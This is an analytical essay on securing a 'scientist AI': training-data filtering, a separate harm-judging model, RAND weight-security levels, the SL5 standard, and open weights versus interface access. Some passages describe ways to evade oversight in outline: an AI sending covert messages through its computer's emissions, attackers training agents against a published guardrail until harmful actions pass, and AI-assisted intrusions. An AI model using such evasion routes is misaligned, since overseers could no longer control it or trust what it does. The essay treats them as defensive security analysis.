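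A good scientist AI might not stay ignorant of dangerous knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues describe language models' surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces in their training data, and they consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The purpose of a scientist AI is to infer what its data do not state, so the better it is at this, the more of the missing knowledge it might work out from ordinary biology and chemistry.

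### One model for research and another for judging harm

A developer could respond by training two Predictors. Scientists would use a research model, F, trained on filtered data. A second model, G, trained on the unfiltered data, would stay on secure servers and be used only to estimate harm. When F produced an answer, the scaffold would apply the usual guardrail rule, with G's estimates of harm in place of F's.

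The same G could check the actions of AI agents. Outsiders would never see its probabilities, only whether the scaffold released an answer or allowed an action. Someone who stole F would get a capable scientific model with large gaps in its knowledge of dangerous subjects. G would still be worth stealing, but far fewer people and machines would need access to it.

Training both F and G need not cost twice as much as training one model. The developer could train F first, then continue training a copy of it on the hazardous data to make G. Deep Ignorance suggests that this would take a lot of further training. The developer would have the data and computers to do it, but a government that had stolen F might have them too.

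A cheaper version needs only one set of weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a filtered language model could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate library and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A scientist AI's scaffold could use such a library to answer the guardrail's questions about harm, and a thief who took only the weights would not get the knowledge. But in their tests, O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the exact text that contained the answer. A guardrail would have to find the right documents for a danger it might not recognise. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a field can search as well as one that has it. Human experts search better than novices, which suggests that it can't. Circuit breaking would not work well with this plan, because it would stop both the guardrail and a thief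 from using the library.

Two full models seem like the better choice, but they leave some problems unsolved. Bengio and colleagues prove their result for a single Predictor and leave interactions among several to future work, so the combination would need its own safety argument. G would have to understand F's answers at least as well as F does, including any new theory that F proposed. And if the developer published F's weights, anyone who downloaded them could run F without G. F's filtering alone would then have to make it safe enough against people with time to retrain it and access to any hazardous data already public.

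Much of the harm from filtering would fall on scientists. A laboratory working on a vaccine against a dangerous virus needs the knowledge that the filter removes, and F would be weakest at that work. Some researchers would have to query G or a similar unfiltered model, with controls on who can use it and what they can ask. This would lose part of the advantage of keeping G away from users. The filter should do little damage to work in materials science or astronomy.

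This division still seems more promising than trying to make one set of weights that contains all the knowledge and is also safe if stolen. It would reduce the damage if the research model were stolen, but G would contain everything the filter had removed, and protecting G would depend entirely on keeping its file secret.

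## Keeping the weights from being stolen

Weight security means preventing people from taking or copying a model's weights without permission. Access security means controlling who uses the model while the developer still holds the weights. The reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, was a failure of access security. A developer can usually end that kind of misuse by closing an account, but it can't recall stolen weights.

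Developers also try to protect their ideas, such as better training methods. Someone who learns how to build a model still has to pay for the computers, data and staff, whereas a thief with finished weights only has to run them. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

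RAND knows of one clear leak of a leading model's weights, and possibly a second, that nobody could reverse. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways attackers could get at model weights. Many are within reach of ordinary criminals. An attacker might use an unpatched software flaw, trick an employee into revealing a password, or find a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. A USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. Other methods, such as reading data from the faint signals that computers emit or seizing a building with troops, usually require the backing of a state. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real systems.

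The experts rated how feasible each attack vector would be for five kinds of attacker, and RAND then put together a set of defences, called a security level, to stop each kind. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), repeats the rough staff size and budget that define each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's rough resources | Some of the defences it adds |
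|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Far fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard |
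| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. RAND says a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the category of attacker that level is meant for, but that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations in the top category. In 2024, RAND believed no one could achieve level 5.

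Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Strong protection against hacking will not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, or protect a second copy left on an unprotected server. RAND therefore calls for independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets through one still faces another. Level 3 requires two layers, level 4 four, and level 5 eight.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 defences would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Most attacks of that kind never become public, so there is little evidence to settle this, and the upper levels are best read as informed judgement about what might work.

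### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, a finding also carried in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Two unnamed people familiar with the matter disclosed the ratings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times on the record that neither fully reaches level 3.

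Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since outsiders may miss defences that a company keeps secret. But according to Faisal, Anthropic itself called its security inadequate for its more capable models in its August risk report, and placed two kinds of attacker out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer does better. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so excluding them fits a rating just below that level, although Anthropic may have meant insiders with a state's help.

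Level 3 may also protect less than it did in 2024, because AI has made attacks cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost was $168, well within the budget of RAND's amateur attacker. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was accidentally given some extra access at the start.

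Real companies are exposed too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was not a crime. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and it is hard to say which side gains more. Still, RAND defined its attackers by what human teams could do, and a team of ten with good AI tools may now be able to do what once took a hundred people.

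LawZero's first system will check other companies' models. If the system runs in customers' data centres, its weights will be about as safe as the customers' own, and each new customer will add another copy to protect.

### What the main defences do

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who can copy the weights has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a theft, whether for money, under threat or because a hacker has taken over their account. The chance of a theft in any year is then about 2% with 20 such people and about 63% with 1,000.

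RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface eases the problem, because most staff need to run the model but don't need to read the weight file. They can send inputs and receive outputs through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

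A two-person rule means that one dishonest employee among the few who handle the file cannot steal the weights alone. The developer can enforce it by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that both are needed to unlock the weights. The two people's risks are linked, because a spy agency that can recruit or hack one of them may well be able to do the same to the other. If each had a one in a thousand chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would therefore be higher than the one in a million expected if the risks were independent.

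Limits on outgoing data still work when the other defences have failed and nobody has noticed. Weights are very large files, and a device that physically cannot send more than a set amount per second makes copying them slow:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ maximum rate

Copying a terabyte of model weights out of a network at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, so a thief could finish within a weekend. At 1 megabyte a second it takes about 12 days, which gives the security staff a fair chance of noticing.

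But 12 days is a short time for an attacker who is prepared to spend years. To stretch the copying over two years, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 16 kilobytes a second. An attacker inside the system might also shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely. If that cut the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, the 12-day copy would take three days. So a developer also needs to track the total amount of data that has left and investigate when it looks wrong.

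Whether a low limit on outgoing data is practical depends on how much data the system must send for legitimate purposes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others said they would not work and would badly harm normal use.

A limit on outgoing data suits a scientist AI because its answers are small. If 10,000 scientists each ask 100 questions a day, and each answer comes with a page or two of explanation (about 5 kilobytes of text), the system sends 5 gigabytes a day. If the developer set the limit at that amount, a thief who used all of it would need 200 days to remove a terabyte. If the answers were bare probabilities of 100 bytes each, the limit could be 100 megabytes a day, and the theft would take about 27 years. A model that only judged harm would need to send even less, since it outputs only a decision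 to release or withhold.

Weights are routinely encrypted on disk and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing protects them during that computation. The chip receives the encrypted weights and decrypts them in a protected area of memory. Its circuits block the rest of the computer from reading that area, so a hacker who controls the server finds only encrypted data. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer can check a cryptographic signature showing that the chip is genuine and is running approved software.

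RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for regular use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained two years later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

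### The SL5 standard

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns these defences into requirements for level 5. It is a first draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. Each of its 43 controls, or individual requirements, adapts an entry in the US government's security guidance. A level 5 system would need many more controls, but the draft concentrates on those that a developer must start on years ahead to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

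Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay within that network in "weight enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The surrounding rooms have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

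Metal shielding keeps radio signals from leaving the rooms, and a second layer encloses the computers that hold the weights. The shielding is partly a defence against the model itself, because an advanced AI might send covert messages by varying its computer's emissions. A Predictor without goals would have no reason to do that, but outsiders could still intercept the emissions.

A developer has to prepare much of this before it discovers that a model is dangerous. The construction plans have to include the shielding. Chips are harder still, because the manufacturer must build in the protected memory and the identity keys before it finalises the design. A customer who asks too late has to wait for a later chip. Buying encryption devices and vetting staff also take time. The aim is for a well-prepared company to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level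 5 Taskforce*, on the SL5 Task Force's website, gives three to six months, and adds that at the present pace level 5 will probably come too late, after AI has begun to automate AI research.

Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between buildings against the most capable states. They also require developers to screen all incoming data for content planted to corrupt a model, but concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. This weakness matters for a scientist AI because it has to keep taking in new papers and measurements from outside.

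A bigger difficulty is that the draft was written for a company that uses its model internally, mainly to automate AI research. The draft forbids outside connections, so scientists elsewhere could not query the model over the internet. They would have to travel to a secure site, or staff would have to screen questions and answers and carry them in and out. This might work for a few important projects, but not for a tool that thousands of scientists use every day. RAND had already said in 2024 that serving a model to users at level 5 would need more research.

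Level 5 would suit a guardrail better, as long as the agents it checked ran on the same isolated network. It fits less well with the two-model plan, in which a secret model, G, judges the answers of a research model, F. If scientists used F online, the scaffold would need a live link to G to release anything. Stealing G through that link would be very slow, because G would output one decision per answer, but the link would still violate the draft's ban on outside connections.

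### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Ideas are harder to guard than files because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and an important one may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for what they call algorithmic insights. Six are specific to ideas, such as reading a screen over somebody's shoulder or drawing an employee into talking about work. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

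About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance, so the ideas behind those algorithms are worth stealing. But protecting them fully would be very burdensome. At the highest of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for insights, researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could have access to more than one of the most secret projects. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection required such measures and that they would be a heavy burden, but disagreed about whether the ideas justified that burden.

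LawZero probably has little reason to go that far. It has already published its design and safety argument, and other researchers need both in order to check them. An organisation can also protect weights and ideas at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas, and something similar seems sensible for a scientist AI. The main exception would be practical knowledge of how to train a very capable Predictor, which could help a well-funded group build one without a guardrail. Stolen weights can also reveal part of that knowledge.

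### What security costs research

Level 5 would slow down anyone who works directly with the weights. Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them, look at the result and try again. The SL5 draft prohibits this inside an enclave, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. It also prevents a developer from training one model across several buildings in the usual way, because any transfer above the data limit must go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become impossible.

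Rosen also says that companies would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, and that these steps could slow the development of their models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). This gives a company racing its competitors a strong reason to put these steps off.

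LawZero is under less commercial pressure, but too much security could delay the work that is supposed to show its system is safe. Researchers have to examine the weights to find out whether training has produced a Predictor without goals, and at level 5 they would do that inside an enclave under the same rules.

The sensible compromise is to match the security level to the model. LawZero can study small prototypes under ordinary protection, since a thief would gain little from them, and save the strictest rules for a Predictor capable enough that a state would want to steal it. LawZero needs to plan that stricter protection before it has such a Predictor.

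### Help from a state

A private developer probably cannot reach level 5 alone. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but an employer can check the answers only against sources that private parties may lawfully use. Governments also reserve some encryption devices for themselves and their contractors, and they have secret information about who is planning an attack.

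Companies can hire some of this expertise, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they have begun to. Former officials bring experience but cannot bring a government's legal powers or current intelligence. Mehta recounts that Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more themselves and that the law should require it.

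A government that vets the staff and guards the building is also well placed to take the model or decide who may use it. RAND's 38 attack vectors include military takeover, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating on their own soil. Technical defences offer little protection against a state that can order the staff to cooperate. This is a serious objection for LawZero in particular, given Bengio's worry about an AI-enabled dictatorship.

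A government could help with less risk by vetting employees and sharing warnings without holding a key to the weights. The developer could split the keys among independent institutions, perhaps in several countries, so that no single government could unlock the weights. Splitting the keys would not stop a state from seizing the machines while the model was running, but it would make it harder to take over the model secretly. International staffing is also a problem for LawZero, which is in Montreal, because the SL5 draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens.

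### Whether a nonprofit could afford it

The SL5 draft gives no overall price, but LawZero's $35 million or so seems very unlikely to cover shielded buildings, special hardware and a large security staff as well as research. A small organisation would also have trouble persuading a chip manufacturer to change its designs.

If larger companies create a market for secure chips and data centres, a nonprofit could buy the chips and rent the space instead of doing everything itself. It would then have to plan for possible insiders among the landlord's employees. A public laboratory that already had guarded buildings and staff with security clearances would start much closer to level 5, but it would also be more exposed to state control.

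Whoever paid the billions needed to train a full-scale scientist AI could probably pay for strong security too, but they might not budget for it from the start. If they didn't, LawZero could still limit what there was to steal by filtering the research model's data or by delaying its most capable Predictor until it could be stored safely.

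## Interface access or open weights

Good security keeps the weights from unauthorized people, but the developer still has to decide whom, if anyone, to share them with. It could keep a scientist AI to itself, let outsiders query it through an interface, give copies of the weights to a few partners, or publish them. If something goes wrong, the developer can close an interface, but it may struggle to get its partners' copies back and cannot undo publication.

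### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to arrangements that let people use a model without having a copy of it. The developer controls how users interact with the system. The arrangement must prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Companies that print DNA to order work in much the same way. They screen each order and send the customer the DNA, but keep the printer in their laboratory.

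In a scientist AI, the guardrail is meant to meet the first condition, and keeping the weights on the developer's servers is meant to meet the second. If the weights leave those servers, the guardrail fails too.

Shevlane considers whether a developer could build restrictions into copies that people run on their own machines, but prefers cloud services, where the developer can tighten the rules later and users can't alter the model because they don't have its files. The case for cloud services should be stronger for a scientist AI, because its training rules forbid teaching the Predictor to refuse.

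Shevlane doubts that developers can publish only the harmless part of a system, because knowledge of how to do something has many uses and "there exists no sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good ones only. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users could not get it to produce text, while others found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Publishing a Predictor without its scaffold would give similarly limited protection, since a few lines of code are enough to send it questions.

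### What the developer keeps at each step

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer the term "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI", because systems can be public to different degrees. The table shows five points on that spectrum as they would apply to a scientist AI.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
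| Internal model | At most, published results | All use | Everything | All use |
| Interface | Answers | Every query and answer | The guardrail, H, α and the model | Any account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from a version trained further on their data | Queries, answers and the new training data | The same, plus the kinds of training it allows | The account and the modified version |
| Weights under contract | A copy on their own machines | What customers report and auditors find | Later versions, if customers install them | The legal right to use the copy |
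| Open weights | A copy for anybody | Only what users choose to make public | Later versions only | Nothing |

Hosted fine-tuning would suit a laboratory with thousands of unpublished measurements. The developer would run the training, so it could require contextualized data and reject records of what the Predictor's own answers had caused, since training on those might bring back the pressure towards goals. A laboratory with less data could include it in queries as context, without changing the weights. Either way, the laboratory would have to send its unpublished results to someone else's servers.

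A contract lets the developer sue a customer who breaks it, but gives the developer little practical control over the customer's copy of the model. Confidential computing could help, because the developer could withhold the key from any chip not running the approved scaffold, including its guardrail, and could later refuse to renew the key. But the customer has the chips in its own building and could attack them physically. This arrangement would probably keep an honest company to its agreement but probably wouldn't stop a hostile government.

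Licence terms on published weights are weaker still. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

A developer can go beyond open weights by also publishing its training code and data, which would let others train their own versions from scratch. For this reason, Bengio put open weights roughly in the middle of the range of openness in his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*.

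### The argument for keeping the weights back

Open models "come with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. People can copy and pass on the weights indefinitely, so a developer that publishes them has to be right about the risks in advance. That is hard, because the harm a model can do also depends on what other technology is available. Suppose a Predictor is fairly harmless when it is released, because few people can carry out the laboratory work its answers suggest. If cheap laboratory robots arrive three years later, the same weights become more dangerous. The operator of an interface could respond by lowering α, but a developer that had published the weights could only warn people.

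Monitoring is the other main concern. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a newsletter post on biological risks, acknowledges that people have repeatedly got past the safeguards on closed models. But the company running a closed model can log every query and flag suspicious patterns. With downloaded weights there is "no API to monitor, no company to refuse the request" (an API is an interface through which programs send queries). Monitoring matters a great deal for a scientist AI, because a series of factual questions may look suspicious only when someone sees them together.

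Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. They considered this poor evidence of safety because model abilities were growing fast and few people were checking for a dangerous threshold.

### The argument for publishing them

The broadest recent statement of the opposing case is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft counts more than 270 companies and organisations among the signatories. The August list includes Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or LawZero.

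The signatories accept that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban on publishing weights, arguing that closed models can also fail or be hacked in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open models, many researchers can look for flaws and build safeguards, and customers can keep their data on their own machines without depending on one supplier. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.

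Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models, makes a related argument about science. It wants American institutions to have models "they can inspect, adapt, and run themselves", partly because their researchers increasingly rely on open models from abroad.

Some signatories also stand to gain. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but a company can sign the letter and still keep its most capable model closed.

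These motives don't make the arguments wrong, but some of the arguments apply more strongly than others to a scientist AI. Privacy is a strong argument, because a laboratory's questions may reveal an unpublished discovery. Independent study matters too, because outsiders need some way to check that training has left the Predictor without goals. Shevlane suggests that a developer could let academics run tests on a private model's internal workings without giving them the model. This would partly answer the objection, although the developer would still decide which tests to allow.

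The argument about defenders is strongest for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it in days. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and manufacture, so giving attackers and defenders the same biological model at the same time probably favours the attackers. Defenders could also use the model through an interface, unless their work is too secret to send to another organisation.

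The hardest objection to interface access is that it concentrates power. Bengio said in the talk that open weights have a good political effect because they share power to some extent. Shevlane replies to the general worry that a developer can keep a model without having full control over who uses it. The developer could hand decisions about access to an outside body, or a government could regulate them. Handing them over helps only if the outside body is independent. Publishing the weights leaves nobody in control of access, but it does not give everyone equal power. A government with a million chips could run far more copies of an open Predictor than a university with a hundred, and could use them for surveillance or weapons research as easily as for medicine.

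### How much a release adds

The letter's signatories accept that release is irreversible, and Bengio accepts that openness helps research, including his own group's. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a release would add to what people can already get, and how long withholding the model would delay others in producing something similar.

The added risk from a release is the difference in risk between a world with it and a world without it. The world without it still contains textbooks, other open models and whatever people can extract from closed ones. As an invented example, suppose that after a developer published a Predictor's weights, the yearly chance of some attack would be six in a million. If the chance would otherwise be one in a million, publication adds 1.8 to the log-odds. If earlier open models have already raised it to five in a million, publication adds only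 0.18. The decision to publish could reasonably differ between the two cases, even though the weights are identical.

The Counterfactual describes a historical case in which a model might have helped attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, but it used the wrong strain. Releasing a model is most dangerous if it would correct errors that no available book or other model would. A calibrated Predictor should be unusually good at exposing false assumptions, so it could add considerable risk even if it was trained on much the same documents as existing language models.

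A developer would have to measure this, perhaps by comparing how well people plan a harmless stand-in task using the new Predictor with how well they plan it using the best open models. The test should use the Predictor without the guardrail.

However, if each release is judged only by the risk it adds, many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers publish one after another, and each model raises the odds of an attack by 20% over the last. Each adds only 0.18 to the log-odds, so a limit of 0.2 would allow them all, but together they multiply the odds by about six. The guardrail has the same problem when it passes each answer in a long series. A sensible release policy would therefore also compare the present risk with a fixed starting point, but this would bar the last developer from publishing because of what the other nine had done. Only a regulator, or the developers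 by agreement, could share out the permitted risk in advance.

When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field, they found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. They noted that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous.

### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model protects people only until somebody else publishes a similarly capable one. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. The gap is still some months in late 2026. The best open models are Chinese, while the leading Western companies generally keep their most capable models closed.

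Let g be the number of months before a comparable open model appears, and T the number of months that defenders need to prepare. If the developer publishes at once, people are exposed for all T months. If it withholds the model, they are exposed for T − g months, or not at all if g is larger than T. The reduction is the smaller of the two numbers:

months of exposure avoided = min(g, T)

Suppose that g is 8 months, and that DNA suppliers and hospitals need 18 months to prepare for a new biological danger. Withholding the model reduces their unprepared period from 18 months to 10. If they need only 6 months, withholding the model eliminates that period. In both cases, withholding gives them at most 8 months to prepare, and less if someone steals the weights in the meantime.

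The time is also useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. If the developer takes three months to recognise the hazard and warn the right people, five of the eight months are left to prepare. A developer that withholds a model and tells nobody why only postpones the problem, and also delays the benefits to scientists who cannot get what they need through an interface.

The general gap may be a poor guide to g for a scientist AI. If nobody else adopts LawZero's training method, others could take much longer to match the Predictor's honesty. But an attacker doesn't need a scientist AI. If an open language model answers the same dangerous questions correctly, g has run out for this purpose. LawZero may also never have the lead. According to the episode summary of *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), critics of its plan think the leading companies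 are moving too fast and spending too much for it to catch up.

There is also a circular element, because g depends partly on what other developers do with published weights, and each release gives slower developers a better starting point. One developer acting alone gains eight months, and a group that included all the leading open developers could gain more.

### A guardrail that everyone can use

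The system's two main jobs, checking other companies' agents and helping scientists, call for conflicting release policies. A guardrail prevents the most harm if every developer of AI agents uses it, including small companies and those in countries that distrust each other. A general scientific Predictor may be too dangerous to spread that widely. But the guardrail is supposed to be at least as capable as the agents it checks, so it may be the same model as the Predictor.

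LawZero could keep the guardrail's weights in one place by hosting it. A company's agent would send each proposed action to LawZero's servers and wait for permission. LawZero could correct mistakes for all customers at once, log every request and cut off a customer who abused the service. The interface could return a single word, which would reveal far less than a probability with reasons, but a refusal could still confirm to a poisoner that a step was dangerous.

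A host that checked every agent's actions might need computers on the scale of the whole industry it served. Suppose a million agents each propose one action every ten seconds. The host would have to run 100,000 checks a second, which means 200,000 Predictor queries, since each check needs two. If the Predictor is as capable as the agents, each query may take about as much computing as the agent's own step. The host could save a lot of computing by checking only actions with serious consequences, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones those were.

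Customers would also have to reveal sensitive data. LawZero plans for the system to analyse the "actions, responses and history" of other AI systems, which will often include trade secrets or medical records. If the service failed, every agent that used it would have to stop or carry on unchecked. Foreign governments might fear that the host's government could switch off the agents in their hospitals.

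Large AI companies would therefore probably insist on running the guardrail in their own data centres, which means giving them the weights under contract. These companies already guard valuable models of their own, so they are better placed than most customers to protect another. But the risk still grows with the number of copies. If each of eight sites has a 2% chance of losing its copy in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 15%.

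Another possibility is to share the training method but not the weights. The 80000_Hours summary describes a plan in which one model serves as both agent and guardrail, answering different kinds of questions. A company could train such a model itself from LawZero's published work. But only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and outsiders would have to check that each one had followed the method.

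Publishing the guardrail would reach the most developers, but it would also let anyone with a copy test attacks on it privately, as often as they like, and even train an agent against it until harmful actions get through. This weakness has little to do with chemistry or biology. The same summary acknowledges that a separately trained agent might learn to get past a guardrail. The operator of a hosted service would at least have a chance of noticing thousands of failed attempts.

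### Smaller guardrails made from a general one

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested distilling narrow models from a general scientist AI. To make a guardrail for programming agents, the developer could collect millions of proposed actions, have the general Predictor estimate how much each would raise the probability of harm, and train a smaller model to reproduce those estimates. The smaller model would learn to recognise dangerous commands without having to answer questions about viruses. It would also be cheaper to run.

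Developers could probably release a narrow guardrail for programming or customer service widely without giving away much dangerous science. The same isn't true of a guardrail for agents in a biology laboratory, because a model that accurately scores the danger of laboratory procedures has learned a good deal about dangerous biology. An attacker with a copy could run thousands of procedures through it and look for the highest scores.

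Narrow models also provide less protection than a capable guardrail is meant to. A small model may miss an unfamiliar attack that the general Predictor would have recognized, and very capable agents are the most likely to devise such attacks. The safety theorem covers only the original Predictor, so a distilled model would need its own safety argument.

One compromise is to run a small model locally and refer doubtful cases to a hosted general model. Out of a million proposed actions, the local model might approve 970,000 and pass on 30,000. The host needs about 3% of the capacity it would need to check every action, and the customer reveals far less to the host. But suppose 100 of the million actions are dangerous and the local model wrongly approves five. Those five never reach the general model, however capable it is. An attacker with a copy of the local model would try to find more like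 them. The host could reduce this risk by also checking a random sample of approved actions and retraining the local model on its mistakes.

This seems the most practical arrangement for ordinary agents. For the most capable agents and those that work with dangerous materials, it would be safer for the general model to check every action with serious consequences, under the host's control or in a well-protected data centre.

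### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open models in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A scientist AI might go from internal tests to a few outside laboratories, then to a wider interface, and perhaps eventually to open weights. Releasing weights cannot be undone, so it makes sense to do it last and learn as much as possible beforehand.

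This example uses invented numbers to estimate the value of waiting to publish a Predictor's weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that publishing them would be disastrous. If the model is safe, open weights bring one unit of benefit a month, and an interface brings half a unit. Three months of testing would detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flag a safe one as dangerous. The interface does no harm, and the calculation ignores any benefit from a dangerous model. The expected results over a year, in rounded units, depend on how bad the disaster would be.

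| Policy | If a disaster costs 100 units | If a disaster costs 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0.8 | −89.2 |
| Interface for three months, then publish if the tests find no danger | 7.5 | −10.6 |
| Interface only | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Testing a model and then publishing its weights is the best policy for the smaller disaster, but for the larger one, the 2% chance that a dangerous model passes the tests outweighs the benefits of publishing, so the developer should keep the weights. A staged release therefore need not end with open weights. Publishing a model that could help cause a pandemic would require tests far more reliable than anyone can currently promise.

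The stages also have to test what people could do with the published weights. A year of trouble-free use through an interface is evidence about the Predictor with its guardrail, but very little evidence about what would happen if someone removed the guardrail, trained the weights further or built an agent around them. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need to hire skilled people to try all three. OpenAI did part of this when it retrained gpt-oss before releasing it.

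For its early systems, LawZero is training small models from scratch and fine-tuning existing open models to behave more like a scientist AI, according to 80000_Hours. If it turns a public language model into a guardrail, people who want the original model's dangerous knowledge can already download that model. Publishing the modified version would add fairly little risk, unless LawZero had trained it on new hazardous data or made it much better at dangerous science. The main reason to withhold it would be to stop attackers from practising against it. LawZero could publish early research versions for others to examine and withhold the exact version that companies rely on.

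### What LawZero, its funders and Bengio have said

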